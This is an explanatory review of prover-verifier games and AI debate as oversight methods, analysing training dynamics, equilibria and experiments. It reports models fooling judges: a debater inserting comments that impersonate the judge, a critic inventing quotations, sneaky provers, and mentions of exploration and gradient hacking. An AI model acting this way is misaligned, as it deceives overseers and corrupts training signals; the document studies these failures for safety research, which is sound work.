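Anil and colleagues compare eight versions of the prover-verifier game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the problem. In four of them, the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy, so it can choose to output the right answer, and the players learn nothing about proofs. The other four are closer to training networks, whose weights have to work on new problems.

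If the verifier leads, it can commit to accepting only valid proofs. The prover's best response is then to send a valid proof whenever one exists, so the verifier makes no errors. Anil and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a pair of strategies is a verifier-leading equilibrium exactly when the verifier accepts every true "yes" given the right proof and no prover can trick it into accepting a false one. If both players choose at the same time, that pair is still a Nash equilibrium, but so is the pair in which the verifier ignores the prover. If the prover leads, the desired pair needn't be an equilibrium at all.

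A small game shows why. The prover sees a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and is trained to make the verifier answer "1" whatever the bit is. It can send only the true bit or a blank, so a message of "1" proves that the bit is 1. Let $a$ be the probability that the prover sends the bit when it is 1, and $b$ the probability that it sends the bit when it is 0. The prover's loss is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the verifier's probability of answering "1".

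Suppose the verifier has already learned its best response to the prover's messages. It then answers "1" to a blank in proportion to how often blanks come from a 1, so its average $q$ over both bits is one half whatever the prover does. Because the logarithm penalises a low $q$ more than it rewards a high one, the prover does best when $q is always one half, which it can achieve by always sending a blank. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of burying facts in noise.

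The failure depends partly on the logarithm in the prover's reward. If the reward were $q$ itself, a leading prover would earn the same average reward from any messages, so it would have no reason to either hide its proofs or send them.

With gradient training, the result depends on the second term of the total derivative. Suppose $a=b=0.5$, with a small smoothing term of 0.05 that keeps the verifier from becoming certain. The plain derivative of the prover's loss with respect to $a$ is about −0.65, so gradient descent makes the prover send more proofs. The total derivative is about +0.26, so a prover that uses it sends fewer. Each proof it sends makes the remaining blanks look more suspicious, which raises the prover's loss more than the proof lowers it.

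Anil and colleagues prove that these tendencies continue throughout training. With plain gradients, the prover ends up sending the proof whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier answers "1" only when it receives one. With the total derivative, the prover ends up sending only blanks. Their proof for plain gradients assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so by speed alone the prover would count as the leader in both cases. The honest outcome depends on the prover not anticipating the verifier's reaction. The result has little bearing on forged proofs, since the rules make them impossible.

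### Testing a verifier by freezing it

Computing reactions required too much compute for larger networks, so Anil and colleagues trained with plain alternating steps. Every verifier-leading equilibrium in their setting is also a Nash equilibrium, so they could look for a Nash equilibrium first and then check whether it was verifier-leading. To do this, they froze the verifier and either kept training the prover or directly optimised individual messages to fool the verifier. This approximates the prover's side of the duality gap.

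In the game with bits and blanks, the verifier took five steps for each prover step and passed both tests perfectly. A verifier trained with a prover whose objective always favored the correct answer had a precision of zero, meaning every "yes" it gave under attack was wrong.

In the task of finding a blue plus sign, the players started with one step each, and the prover received up to 15 steps per verifier step once the verifier was doing well. The verifier's precision was 1.0 against further prover training and 0.99 against optimised messages. Its performance fluctuated throughout training, so Anil and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. The results show that training could find a robust verifier on a small task, but not that the verifier would stay robust as training continued.

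### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family solving grade-school mathematics problems. A single prover model played two roles, depending on its prompt. It earned rewards for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in the helpful role and of incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. Their main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

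In each training round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The verifier then stayed fixed while the prover trained against it with PPO. In the main run, the round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's right ones. Both models then went back to their initial weights, and only the verifier's training data changed between rounds.

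Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game is at a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover always gives correct solutions that the verifier accepts and no sneaky prover can fool the verifier. The theorem assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and that every solution that fits the prover's role earns more than every solution that doesn't. The proof also assumes that some available verifier makes no errors, which is doubtful for a verifier a thousand times smaller than the prover. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of finding the equilibrium efficiently with neural networks.

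The theorem doesn't guarantee readable solutions either. A verifier that could solve every problem alone would satisfy the theorem without using the prover's reasoning. Any gain in legibility has to come from the verifier's limitations, and the experiments are consistent with this. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but poorly legible solutions, and did not become more robust over the rounds. Training became unstable and produced weak provers when the verifier was a tenth the size of the main one.

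Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected about 16,000 judgements. Training only for correct answers had produced an accurate model whose solutions were hard to judge and eventually almost unreadable. Over the rounds of prover-verifier training, the helpful prover's solutions were more often correct, and people judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, they were as legible as the initial model's solutions and more often correct, though less often correct than those produced by training only for correct answers.

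People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. That result is weaker because it comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their accuracy.

Kirchner and colleagues measured robustness by training new sneaky provers against each round's verifier and counting the steps until one succeeded. The count generally rose from round to round. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until the fourth round.

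### Letting the verifier ask questions

In these games the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day show that Anil and colleagues' equivalence can fail when either player may use a wider range of strategies. They also show that a single message limits the players to problems in the class NP, where every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. If the verifier can ask a series of questions, the players can in principle handle PSPACE, the much larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. A verifier that can cross-examine two provers who can't communicate can handle an even larger class. Other versions add players to ensure that the verifier learns nothing beyond the answer.

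In the version with questions, the valid proof systems are exactly the approximate verifier-leading equilibria. The theorem requires each player to minimize its worst-case loss over all problems, while ordinary training lowers the average loss.

In their first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two small graphs were the same apart from the labels on their nodes. When it could question the prover, it learned to classify almost perfectly. It could pick a random node in one graph and ask the prover for a similar node in the other. The other protocols brought no improvement, though Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to how well the task suits one prover and a verifier that asks questions.

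In the second experiment, GPT-4o models acted as provers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini decided whether a program met its specification or contained a planted bug. The players trained by expert iteration, in which a model generates many transcripts and then learns from the successful ones. In each of eight rounds, both models started afresh and trained on the transcripts of all earlier rounds. The two protocols with questions did best, improving accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone.

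Part of that improvement may come from the training method. The lone verifier began by rejecting too many programs, and learning only from its correct verdicts made this worse. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verdicts with the true answers, the lone verifier's accuracy rose sharply, while the interactive protocols' average accuracy changed little. This change also reduced worst-case failures under every protocol. None of these experiments used the total derivative or LOLA, so they test the protocols rather than the Stackelberg training methods.

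### Separating the answer from the proof

The accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues gave up for legibility is known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 percentage points (60% against 80%). To avoid it, they trained a solver only for correctness and froze it. A second model, the translator, then rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it. The translator had to keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong one in its sneaky role.

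The solver and translator started from Llama 2 7B and the verifier from Qwen2 1.5B, both small open models. The translators and the verifier restarted from their base models in every round. The verifier trained on stored outputs from all translators so far, with each round weighted twice as heavily as the one before. The latest translators therefore supplied about half of the training mixture, and those from three rounds earlier about 6%.

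On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time and the decoupled system 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game reached 22.3%. The first two figures nearly match because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so they aren't evidence that the proofs were good. Kim and Lee point out that the ordinary game may also have done badly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

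The evidence on checkability is thin. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee plot only these two of their eight rounds, and they didn't test legibility on people. In the one example they print, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's proof is shorter, but it leaves out the addition that separates the right answer from the wrong one. It computes 126 for today and then gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translator writes essentially the same steps and answers 126.

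### Do resets prevent cycling or hide it?

The schedules differ in which player they freeze, what they restart, and whether they keep old opponents.

| Schedule | Who leads | What is frozen | What restarts | Old opponents kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal learning rates | The slower player, if the game is zero-sum | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Several follower steps | The player that steps less often, if the game is zero-sum | The leader, during the follower's steps | Nothing | No |
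| Total derivative | The player whose gradient includes the reaction | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| First prover-verifier experiments | Neither | The verifier, but only for testing | Nothing | No |
| Helpful and sneaky provers | The verifier, in theory | Each player while the other trains | Both players, every round | Yes, earlier rounds in equal shares |
| Interactive proofs on code | The verifier, in theory | Both players while they generate transcripts | Both players, every round | Yes, all past transcripts |
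| Decoupled game | The verifier, in theory | The solver throughout; each other player while its opponent trains | Translators and verifier, every round | Yes, with the latest making up about half |

Freezing one player turns each phase into ordinary training on a fixed objective, so the players can't circle within a phase, though they may still circle across rounds. The verifier in these schedules doesn't fully lead, because it learns from stored solutions without anticipating how the next prover will respond.

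Matching pennies can illustrate the separate effects of resetting a player's network and training it against old opponents. Suppose in every round Even learns from a record of Odd's past choices, and shows heads as often as heads appears in that record. Odd then trains against the frozen Even and picks whichever side Even shows less often. If the record contains only Odd's latest choice, Even switches between always heads and always tails forever. Restarting Even's network every round doesn't stop the switching, because a new network trained to the optimum on the same record learns the same strategy.

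If the record weights every round equally, heads and tails stay almost balanced. Odd still jumps between them, but Even's last iterate converges to a one-half probability of heads and is within about 0.06 of it after nine rounds. If each round counts twice as much as the one before, as in the decoupled game, Even's probability ends up alternating between about one third and two thirds. Keeping old opponents can therefore stop Even's cycling, but not if their weight shrinks too quickly.

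Unlike Even, a real verifier may be able to learn a rule that catches every wrong solution, and then no new trick would make it change. The danger is that it learns to catch the latest trick and forgets an older one. A reset could make this hard to notice, because each round starts a new training curve that can look successful by itself. Testing each new verifier against the sneaky provers from all earlier rounds would reveal the problem. A reset also makes one measurement easier to interpret, because if the number of steps needed to fool the verifier rises, the cause can't be that the prover's weights deteriorated over earlier rounds.

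That number rose in Kirchner and colleagues' main experiment, which is some evidence against cycling over those few rounds. But they chose the mixture of old and new solutions partly because it made robustness rise from round to round, so the trend is weaker evidence of how an untuned schedule would behave. When they used a different reward, with a fixed penalty whenever the prover's solution didn't fit its role, the number fell from the first round to the third and began to rise only from the fifth. They suspect that the two provers' styles had become so different that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the error. A small classifier could tell the two provers apart throughout that run, but did little better than chance in the last round of the main experiment.

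## Which honest equilibria can gradient training hold on to?

Further training can undo a verifier that catches every known trick. Whether this happens depends largely on what each player would lose by changing strategy. In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) prove that only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under continuous-time follow-the-regularised-leader learning. An equilibrium is strict if any player who changes strategy alone does worse, and asymptotically stable if play that starts close enough stays close and converges to it. Earlier work had already shown that strict equilibria are stable in this sense.

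The proof extends the volume argument behind the recurrence in matching pennies. Flokas and colleagues show that learning preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoffs in every finite game, so no equilibrium that uses every action can attract all nearby play. A strict equilibrium can still attract nearby play because it is infinitely far away in that space. The best action's lead in accumulated payoff keeps growing, so a region can keep moving outward without shrinking.

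Real training learns from samples, so its payoff estimates are noisy. In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) prove the same rule for discrete steps with noisy payoffs, even if each player sees only the payoff of the action it took. If the step sizes shrink suitably, play that starts near a strict equilibrium converges to it with probability as close to 1 as desired. For mixed equilibria, the proof shows only that play leaves a region smaller than about one update.

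In *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) study a continuous-time model with random shocks to the payoffs. They show that, in any game and at any noise level, every player gets within finite time arbitrarily close to always choosing one action. They also show that play can converge only to an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

Optimistic steps with exact payoffs are an exception, since they converge to the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies. But Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games*, report that the rule has since been extended to optimistic methods, so the exception presumably depends on the payoffs having no noise. A permanent KL penalty can also stabilise a mixed equilibrium, because it changes the payoffs. The regulariser in follow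 the regularised leader doesn't change the payoffs, and its influence shrinks as they accumulate.

For a training protocol, the question is therefore whether honesty is strictly best or only one part of a mixture.

### A game of cheating and checking

A made-up game, not taken from any of these papers, shows the difference. A prover cheats with probability $p$ and a verifier checks with probability $q$. Cheating earns the prover 1 if the verifier doesn't check and −1 if it does, while honesty earns 0. Checking costs the verifier 0.2, and missing a cheat costs it 1. The expected payoffs are

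$$u_P=p(1-2q),\qquad u_V=-0.2q-p(1-q),$$

so the prover's gradient is $1-2q$ and the verifier's is $p-0.2$. If the prover never cheats, the verifier does best to stop checking, and then the prover does best to cheat. The only equilibrium is $p=0.2$, $q=0.5$.

Gradient play makes honesty and checking rise and fall in turn. Frequent checking drives cheating down, but once cheating falls below 20%, checking isn't worth its cost. The verifier then checks less, and cheating returns. Each simultaneous step of size $\eta$ multiplies

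$$(p-0.2)^2+2(q-0.5)^2$$

by $1+2\eta^2$, so play spirals outward until $p$ reaches zero. With $\eta=0.1$, it ends up in a cycle of about 46 steps, in which cheating climbs from zero to about 45% and falls back, while checking swings between about 34% and 70%. For about eight steps in each cycle the prover doesn't cheat at all, so an engineer who stopped training then could mistake it for an honest one.

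Extragradient steps would reach the equilibrium, but the prover cheats there too, and half of its cheats go undetected. With a harsher penalty, even more would go undetected. If the penalty for a detected cheat were 9 instead of 1, the verifier would check only 10% of the time at equilibrium. The prover would still cheat 20% of the time, because its equilibrium cheating rate depends only on the verifier's payoffs. The rate equals the verifier's loss from checking divided by its loss from a missed cheat. Undetected cheats would therefore rise from 10% of all answers to 18%.

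A penalty for moving away from a reference policy has a similar limitation. Suppose the prover's penalty is $\tfrac14p^2$ and the verifier's is $\tfrac14(q-0.5)^2$. Training with small steps now converges, but the prover still cheats about 18% of the time.

### Keeping the verifier alert

If the verifier loses nothing by checking, its gradient is $p$, so it never checks less often and the prover eventually stops cheating. Starting from $p=0.2$ and $q=0.3$, training with very small steps leads to an honest prover and a verifier that checks about 74% of the time. This equilibrium isn't strict, because when the prover never cheats, the verifier gets the same payoff whether it checks or not. Random updates could therefore push $q$ below one half. The prover would then cheat again until the verifier's updates raised $q$ back above one half.

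Honesty becomes a strict equilibrium if the protocol makes checking automatic. The verifier then has no choice to make, and the prover loses 1 whenever it cheats. With $\eta=0.1$, the prover stops cheating within ten gradient steps, wherever it starts.

Another solution is to plant wrong answers among the submissions. If a quarter of all submissions are deliberately wrong and the prover writes the rest, the verifier's gain from checking is $0.05+0.75p$, which is positive even when the prover is honest. Always checking and never cheating is then a strict equilibrium, even though the verifier still incurs a 0.2 penalty for checking. The sneaky prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained may have a similar effect, because it keeps giving the verifier wrong solutions to catch. Reusing stored cheats could also have this effect.

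These solutions assume that checks catch every cheat. If they catch only a fraction $c$ of them, cheating earns $1-2c$ on average even with constant checking. At $c=0.4$, the prover does strictly best by always cheating, and training would hold on to that equilibrium just as firmly.

### When several honest strategies tie

A language model can express the same honest answer in many ways. If two versions always earn the same reward, neither can be part of a strict equilibrium. Boone and Mertikopoulos therefore extend the theory from single equilibria to sets of strategies. They call a set *closed under better replies* if, when everyone's strategy comes from the set, any player who switches to a strategy outside it does worse. Under regularised learning, a set and its mixtures are stable and attract nearby play if and only if the set is closed in this way.

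A closed set can contain two versions of a correct proof, but keeping the verifier able to reject forgeries is again a problem. In the task of finding a blue plus sign, no message convinces the verifier when there is no plus, so an honest prover loses nothing by sending noise instead of a clever forgery. If the prover sends noise, a verifier that can no longer reject forgeries scores as well as before. Any closed set that contains the honest pair must therefore also contain verifiers that accept forgeries, and the prover gains by cheating against them.

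The unwanted equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover fails the same test. If the prover happens to send useful messages, the verifier gains by listening. Training therefore doesn't have to stay at this equilibrium, though small gradients could still keep it nearby for a long time.

### Frozen judges, trained judges and shared weights

In the debates that Kenton and colleagues trained, the judge is frozen, so it is part of the rules rather than a player, and Alice and Bob play a constant-sum game. Penalties for length and format are an exception, because a critique that exceeds the word limit lowers Bob's payoff without raising Alice's. When both players follow the length and format rules, their payoffs sum to 1.

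If a constant-sum game has a strict equilibrium, it has no other equilibrium. If there were a second one, a player could switch to its strategy from that equilibrium without losing anything, but at a strict equilibrium any player who switches alone does worse. So if honest debate were a strict equilibrium, training would have no dishonest equilibrium to settle at. But the judge's errors are part of the game's rules, so the only equilibrium could be one in which Alice fools the judge.

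Training the judge alongside the debaters lets it learn to catch new tricks, but it also adds a third learner. If the judge is rewarded for correct verdicts, its reward partly aligns with that of whichever debater is right, and the three payoffs usually don't add up to a constant. Such a game can have several strict equilibria, each attracting nearby strategies, so the starting weights may determine where training ends. The verifier in a prover-verifier game is a judge of this kind, trained alongside only one other learner.

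When one network plays both roles, each role's gradient also changes the other role's strategy. The game $xy$ shows the effect. Suppose the shared network has weights $u$ and $v$, and the strategies are $x=u+sv$ and $y=v+su$, where $s$ measures how much the roles share. If each role follows its own gradient, the strategies change in continuous time at the rates

$$\dot x=2sx-(1+s^2)y,\qquad \dot y=(1+s^2)x-2sy.$$

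The eigenvalues are $\pm i(1-s^2)$. Sharing weights slows the rotation but adds no contraction, so simultaneous steps still spiral outward for $s$ between 0 and 1. At $s=1$ the two strategies are identical and their gradients cancel, so training never moves from its starting point.

Sharing weights can also interfere with a strict equilibrium. Near such an equilibrium, Alice's gradient favours her honest strategy if she has her own weights. If she shares them with Bob, a larger gradient from his role could push her away from that strategy while he is still learning. The stability theorems don't cover this case because they assume separate learners.

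### What prover-estimator debate needs from training

In prover-estimator debate, Alice (the prover) answers a question and divides her argument into subclaims, and Bob (the estimator) gives each subclaim a probability. Alice reports whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She earns a reward for identifying the direction of an error, then chooses a subclaim to examine next. The game is zero-sum, and the stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, where $\rho$ limits how strongly errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* corrects the original definition of this condition, which contained an error that undermined the main theorem.

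For a debate of depth $d$, an honest Alice with a suitable argument earns an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does. For any Alice, some Bob can limit her average payoff to about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. The paper concludes that an engineer could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded.

That works only if Bob plays close to a best response. Against a poor Bob, an Alice who is often wrong could earn as much. The signal may also be weak. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, an honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of only $1/256$, while the last round alone can add or subtract up to 1. The equilibrium theorem guarantees 95% correct answers only if both players are within about 0.00004 of their best payoffs.

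The proof constructs a good Bob by online gradient descent. Each step needs the true answers, so nobody could run this algorithm in practice. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training would find one. The paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, which makes Alice the slow leader.

Honesty is strictly best for Alice's main answer, but by a small margin. If Bob's estimates are all correct, she earns $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Bob also has a strict reason to be honest about the main answer if Alice is honest and points out his errors. Misstating its probability by $\delta$ then costs him at least

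$$\big(\rho^{-d}-\rho^{-(d+1)}\big)\,\delta,$$

or about $0.012\,\delta$ in the example. But when Bob's estimates are correct, Alice earns nothing by challenging them. If she stops, Bob gains by understating the probability of her answer. As with free checking, his errors would make challenges worthwhile again, so her alertness should recover, but the honest pair isn't a strict equilibrium.

A small margin also slows learning. Suppose a single weight controls Alice's probability of giving a wrong answer, as in the one-weight version of matching pennies. If a correct answer earns 1 more than a wrong one, plain gradient play takes about 1,000 units of time to reduce this probability from one half to 0.001. With a margin of $1/256$, it takes about 260,000.

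### What the safety case needs from training

The argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires an approximate *global* equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. According to the sketch, models should approach one with enough training because training rewards good play. This isn't a safe general assumption, because in the cheating-and-checking game both players follow their own rewards at every step and play still cycles.

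The sketch's main concern is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain well-rewarded strategies so that training won't reinforce them. It also mentions local minima and gradient hacking, in which a model uses its knowledge of the training process to manipulate it. It doesn't mention cycling, which could also produce the diminishing returns that the sketch treats as evidence of convergence, since the players don't improve from one cycle to the next.

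One test in the sketch would help detect cycling. An engineer freezes Alice, trains Bob further and checks whether Alice's reward falls. This estimates Bob's half of the duality gap, and freezing Bob while training Alice estimates Alice's half.

None of the convergence results described earlier covers either proposal for language models.

| Result | What training reaches | What is missing for debate |
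|---|---|---|
| Optimistic steps in zero-sum matrix games | A global equilibrium, with exact payoffs | A network can't adjust the probability of every strategy separately |
| A slow leader and a fast follower | A point where the leader's loss against a best response is nearly flat | The leader may have a much better choice elsewhere, and the payoff must be concave in the follower's weights |
| Stability of strict equilibria | A strict equilibrium, from nearby | Honest play often involves ties, and training must first get close |
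| Very wide networks with one hidden layer | An approximate Nash equilibrium, with high probability | Language models have many layers, and the payoffs need a special structure |

The first result comes closest to what both proposals need, because in a zero-sum matrix game with randomised strategies, a global equilibrium also gives the leader its best commitment. Debate-like games can have exponentially many strategies, and the paper on prover-estimator debate cites a 2023 study by Xinyi Chen and colleagues that aims to design efficient learning algorithms for such games.

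The safety case also requires training to stay at the equilibrium, because the developers would keep training the model after deployment and rely on a limit on its error rate. Cycling could push the error rate above that limit even if the average never changed. In the cheating-and-checking game, the prover cheats 20% of the time on average over a full cycle, the same rate as at the equilibrium, but about 45% of the time at the worst point.

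## What has happened when language models were trained to debate?

Few groups have trained language models to debate, and the win rate, the easiest number to track, is a poor guide to convergence. In the earlier cycle of matching pennies, Even and Odd show heads with probabilities $(0.8, 0.5)$, $(0.5, 0.2)$, $(0.2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.8)$, then start again. Even wins half the time at every stage, as it would at equilibrium. The win rate would also stay level if two debaters were improving at the same speed.

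Cross-play, which matches saved copies (checkpoints) of the two players from different points in training, is more informative. In the cycle, the first version of Even wins 50% of games against the first version of Odd, 32% against the second, 50% against the third and 68% against the fourth. If Odd were only improving, Even's win rate would fall and then level off. It recovers because Odd has abandoned the strategy that beat Even.

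The checkpoints have to be far enough apart to show this. Suppose the engineer compares each Even only with the Odds just before and after it. The first and third Evens each win 68% of the time against the earlier Odd and 32% against the later one, and the other two Evens win half the time against both. These results make it look as if Odd never stops improving.

An engineer can also freeze one player and train a fresh opponent against it. Any improvement over the old opponent is a lower bound on that side's share of the duality gap. A fresh Odd trained against the first Even would learn to always show tails and win 80% of the time instead of 50%. A fresh Odd would gain nothing against the second Even, which plays heads half the time, although that pair isn't at equilibrium either. Odd is the predictable player in that pair, so the engineer has to test both sides.

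Debaters at equilibrium may still be fooling a frozen judge, so researchers test debate training on questions with known answers. In an early example, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained models to argue for assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions. The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, but not when a single model was trained to persuade it without an opponent. Because the debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time, the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose the right one.

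### Two debaters in one network

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026 with the game described at the start, in which Alice solves a problem, Bob criticises her solution and a frozen judge votes. The problems resembled those in a demanding American school competition. One network of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice and Bob, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The judge got 66.7% of the validation problems right when it solved them itself. Alice's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

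For comparison, the team trained Alice with the judge but without Bob, and also with rewards based on the true answers. In the other runs, the team used the true answers only to measure progress.

| Source of Alice's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge, after a debate | 4 | 74.7% | Roughly level |
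| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | Roughly level |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods, but that is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but admit that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. Finding each run's peak also required the true answers, so how well accuracy holds up after the peak matters more.

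Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's reward went up while her accuracy went down. With Bob in the game, these tricks didn't appear, and the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer.

The team cut the learning rate fourfold in the debate runs to keep them stable. Smaller steps can stop an outward spiral if the game has some contraction, but in a game like $xy$ they only slow it, so a run could look stable because it was spiralling outward too slowly to notice. Kenton and colleagues don't describe what went wrong at the higher rate, so the cut is only weak evidence that training spiralled outward. The lower rate may also have delayed any tricks Alice would eventually have learned. The three runs without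 a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how large any such delay was.

### What the cross-play grid can rule out

The team matched each player against opponents from the same checkpoint and from checkpoints 5% of the training run earlier and later. Against a fixed Bob, later versions of Alice won more often until about 40% of the way through training. Against a fixed Alice, later versions of Bob did better until about 25% of the way through. After those points, neither player improved consistently, and the team saw no clear cycling.

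This is reasonable evidence against a large cycle lasting a substantial part of the run. In such a cycle, comparisons between nearby checkpoints would keep showing improvement, as they do in matching pennies, but here the improvement stopped. The grid could still miss a faster cycle. If one cycle took 10% of the run, the opponents from 5% earlier and 5% later would be identical, and the results would show no consistent trend. The grid could also miss a small cycle hidden by noise.

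Training may not have stopped completely, either. The judge's correlation with the truth still declined during debate, though more slowly than without a critic. So the run looks more like settling or slow drift than circling.

Nobody knows whether the debate training settled near an equilibrium, because Kenton and colleagues don't report training a fresh opponent against either final player. They did train a Bob against a frozen Alice, but that Alice was Gemini 2.5 Flash, not the debate-trained model, and Bob's reward depended on the true answers. Bob learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He can apparently recognise errors that he struggles to get the judge to accept, which may be one reason debate levelled off below training on the true answers.

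Some evidence suggests that the result doesn't depend on a favourable start. In one test, the team instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy began much lower, but she learned to ignore the instruction during training and reached a similar peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a prompt is probably easier to override than a habit learned in earlier training.

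### Why Bob needed a word limit

In preliminary experiments without word limits, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed during training.

This failure looks most like convergence to a bad equilibrium, though the team doesn't publish training curves for these runs. As long as the judge favours long critiques, training gives Bob no incentive to shorten them. Extragradient steps wouldn't help, since they could lead to the same equilibrium. Bob's dominance could also stall Alice's training. If all eight votes go against every solution she writes, right and wrong solutions both earn zero, so the reward gives her no learning signal. A GAN's generator has the same problem when the discriminator confidently rejects everything it produces.

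The team solved the problem by adding a word limit to the game. Bob's critiques could have at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he lost reward in proportion to any excess. His private reasoning had no limit. The four debate runs, three with different limits and one with a different prompt, had similar peaks and training curves. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy held. But a limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error.

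Even with the limits, Bob wasn't honest. His default prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, and when he couldn't find a real mistake he objected to ambiguous wording. The team accepts this in principle because it would deploy only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. It compares Bob to a defence lawyer, who argues the case regardless of the truth. The team therefore needs only Alice's solution to be right, which is a weaker goal than an equilibrium in which both debaters are honest.

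A weaker judge made Bob's behaviour worse. When the team switched off the judge's reasoning and limited the judge to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. When Alice could reply to Bob, her accuracy with the weaker judge nearly matched her accuracy in the ordinary debate with the standard judge.

The effect of debate varies a lot between judge models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated without any training. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to about 79%, although a difference that size could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also studies debate without training, and lists convergence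 among the assumptions it doesn't test. According to Kenton and colleagues, the study found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Does the critic need to learn?

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained Alice against frozen critics, which avoids the two-player problem because only Alice learns. She did no better than without a critic, or did worse, and they conclude that Bob has to train alongside her. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, also report that a critic that learns works better than a fixed one on factual writing and code.

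Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result in 2026 without updating any weights. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, a weaker model estimated the chance that the solution was correct. To imitate a better-trained critic, the group drew several critiques at random and kept the most damaging one. To imitate a better-trained Alice, it drew several solutions and kept the one that held up best against the critic.

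Optimising Alice directly against the judge made her less accurate on a coding benchmark, because she chose solutions that fooled the judge. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this. Making the critic stronger did not measurably change her accuracy on any of the three benchmarks. Arcadia Alignment cautions that its method couldn't detect a small benefit, and that the critic might matter more if Alice were under stronger pressure.

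The amount of pressure may explain the disagreement. Choosing the best of 20 solutions can make any kind of solution at most 20 times as common. If one solution in 1,000 impersonates the judge, selection can raise that share to at most 2%, whereas training without a critic raised it to nearly 100%. Training Alice for thousands of steps gives far more opportunity to find what a fixed critic misses. Kenton and colleagues' frozen critics were also different models, which may have made them worse critics for other reasons.

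Arcadia Alignment's method also can't show whether training goes in circles. It first computes the critic's response to each solution and then lets Alice choose, which is the order of moves in a Stackelberg game. It is therefore useful for studying where training ought to end, but not how two networks that learn simultaneously would get there.

### Accurate solutions and false criticism

Carro and colleagues' review of debate training cites one other language-model experiment from 2026, by Wells and colleagues. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Alice's accuracy on competition mathematics rose during training. With the weaker judge, it ended between the accuracies of a model trained with the judge alone and a model trained on the true answers.

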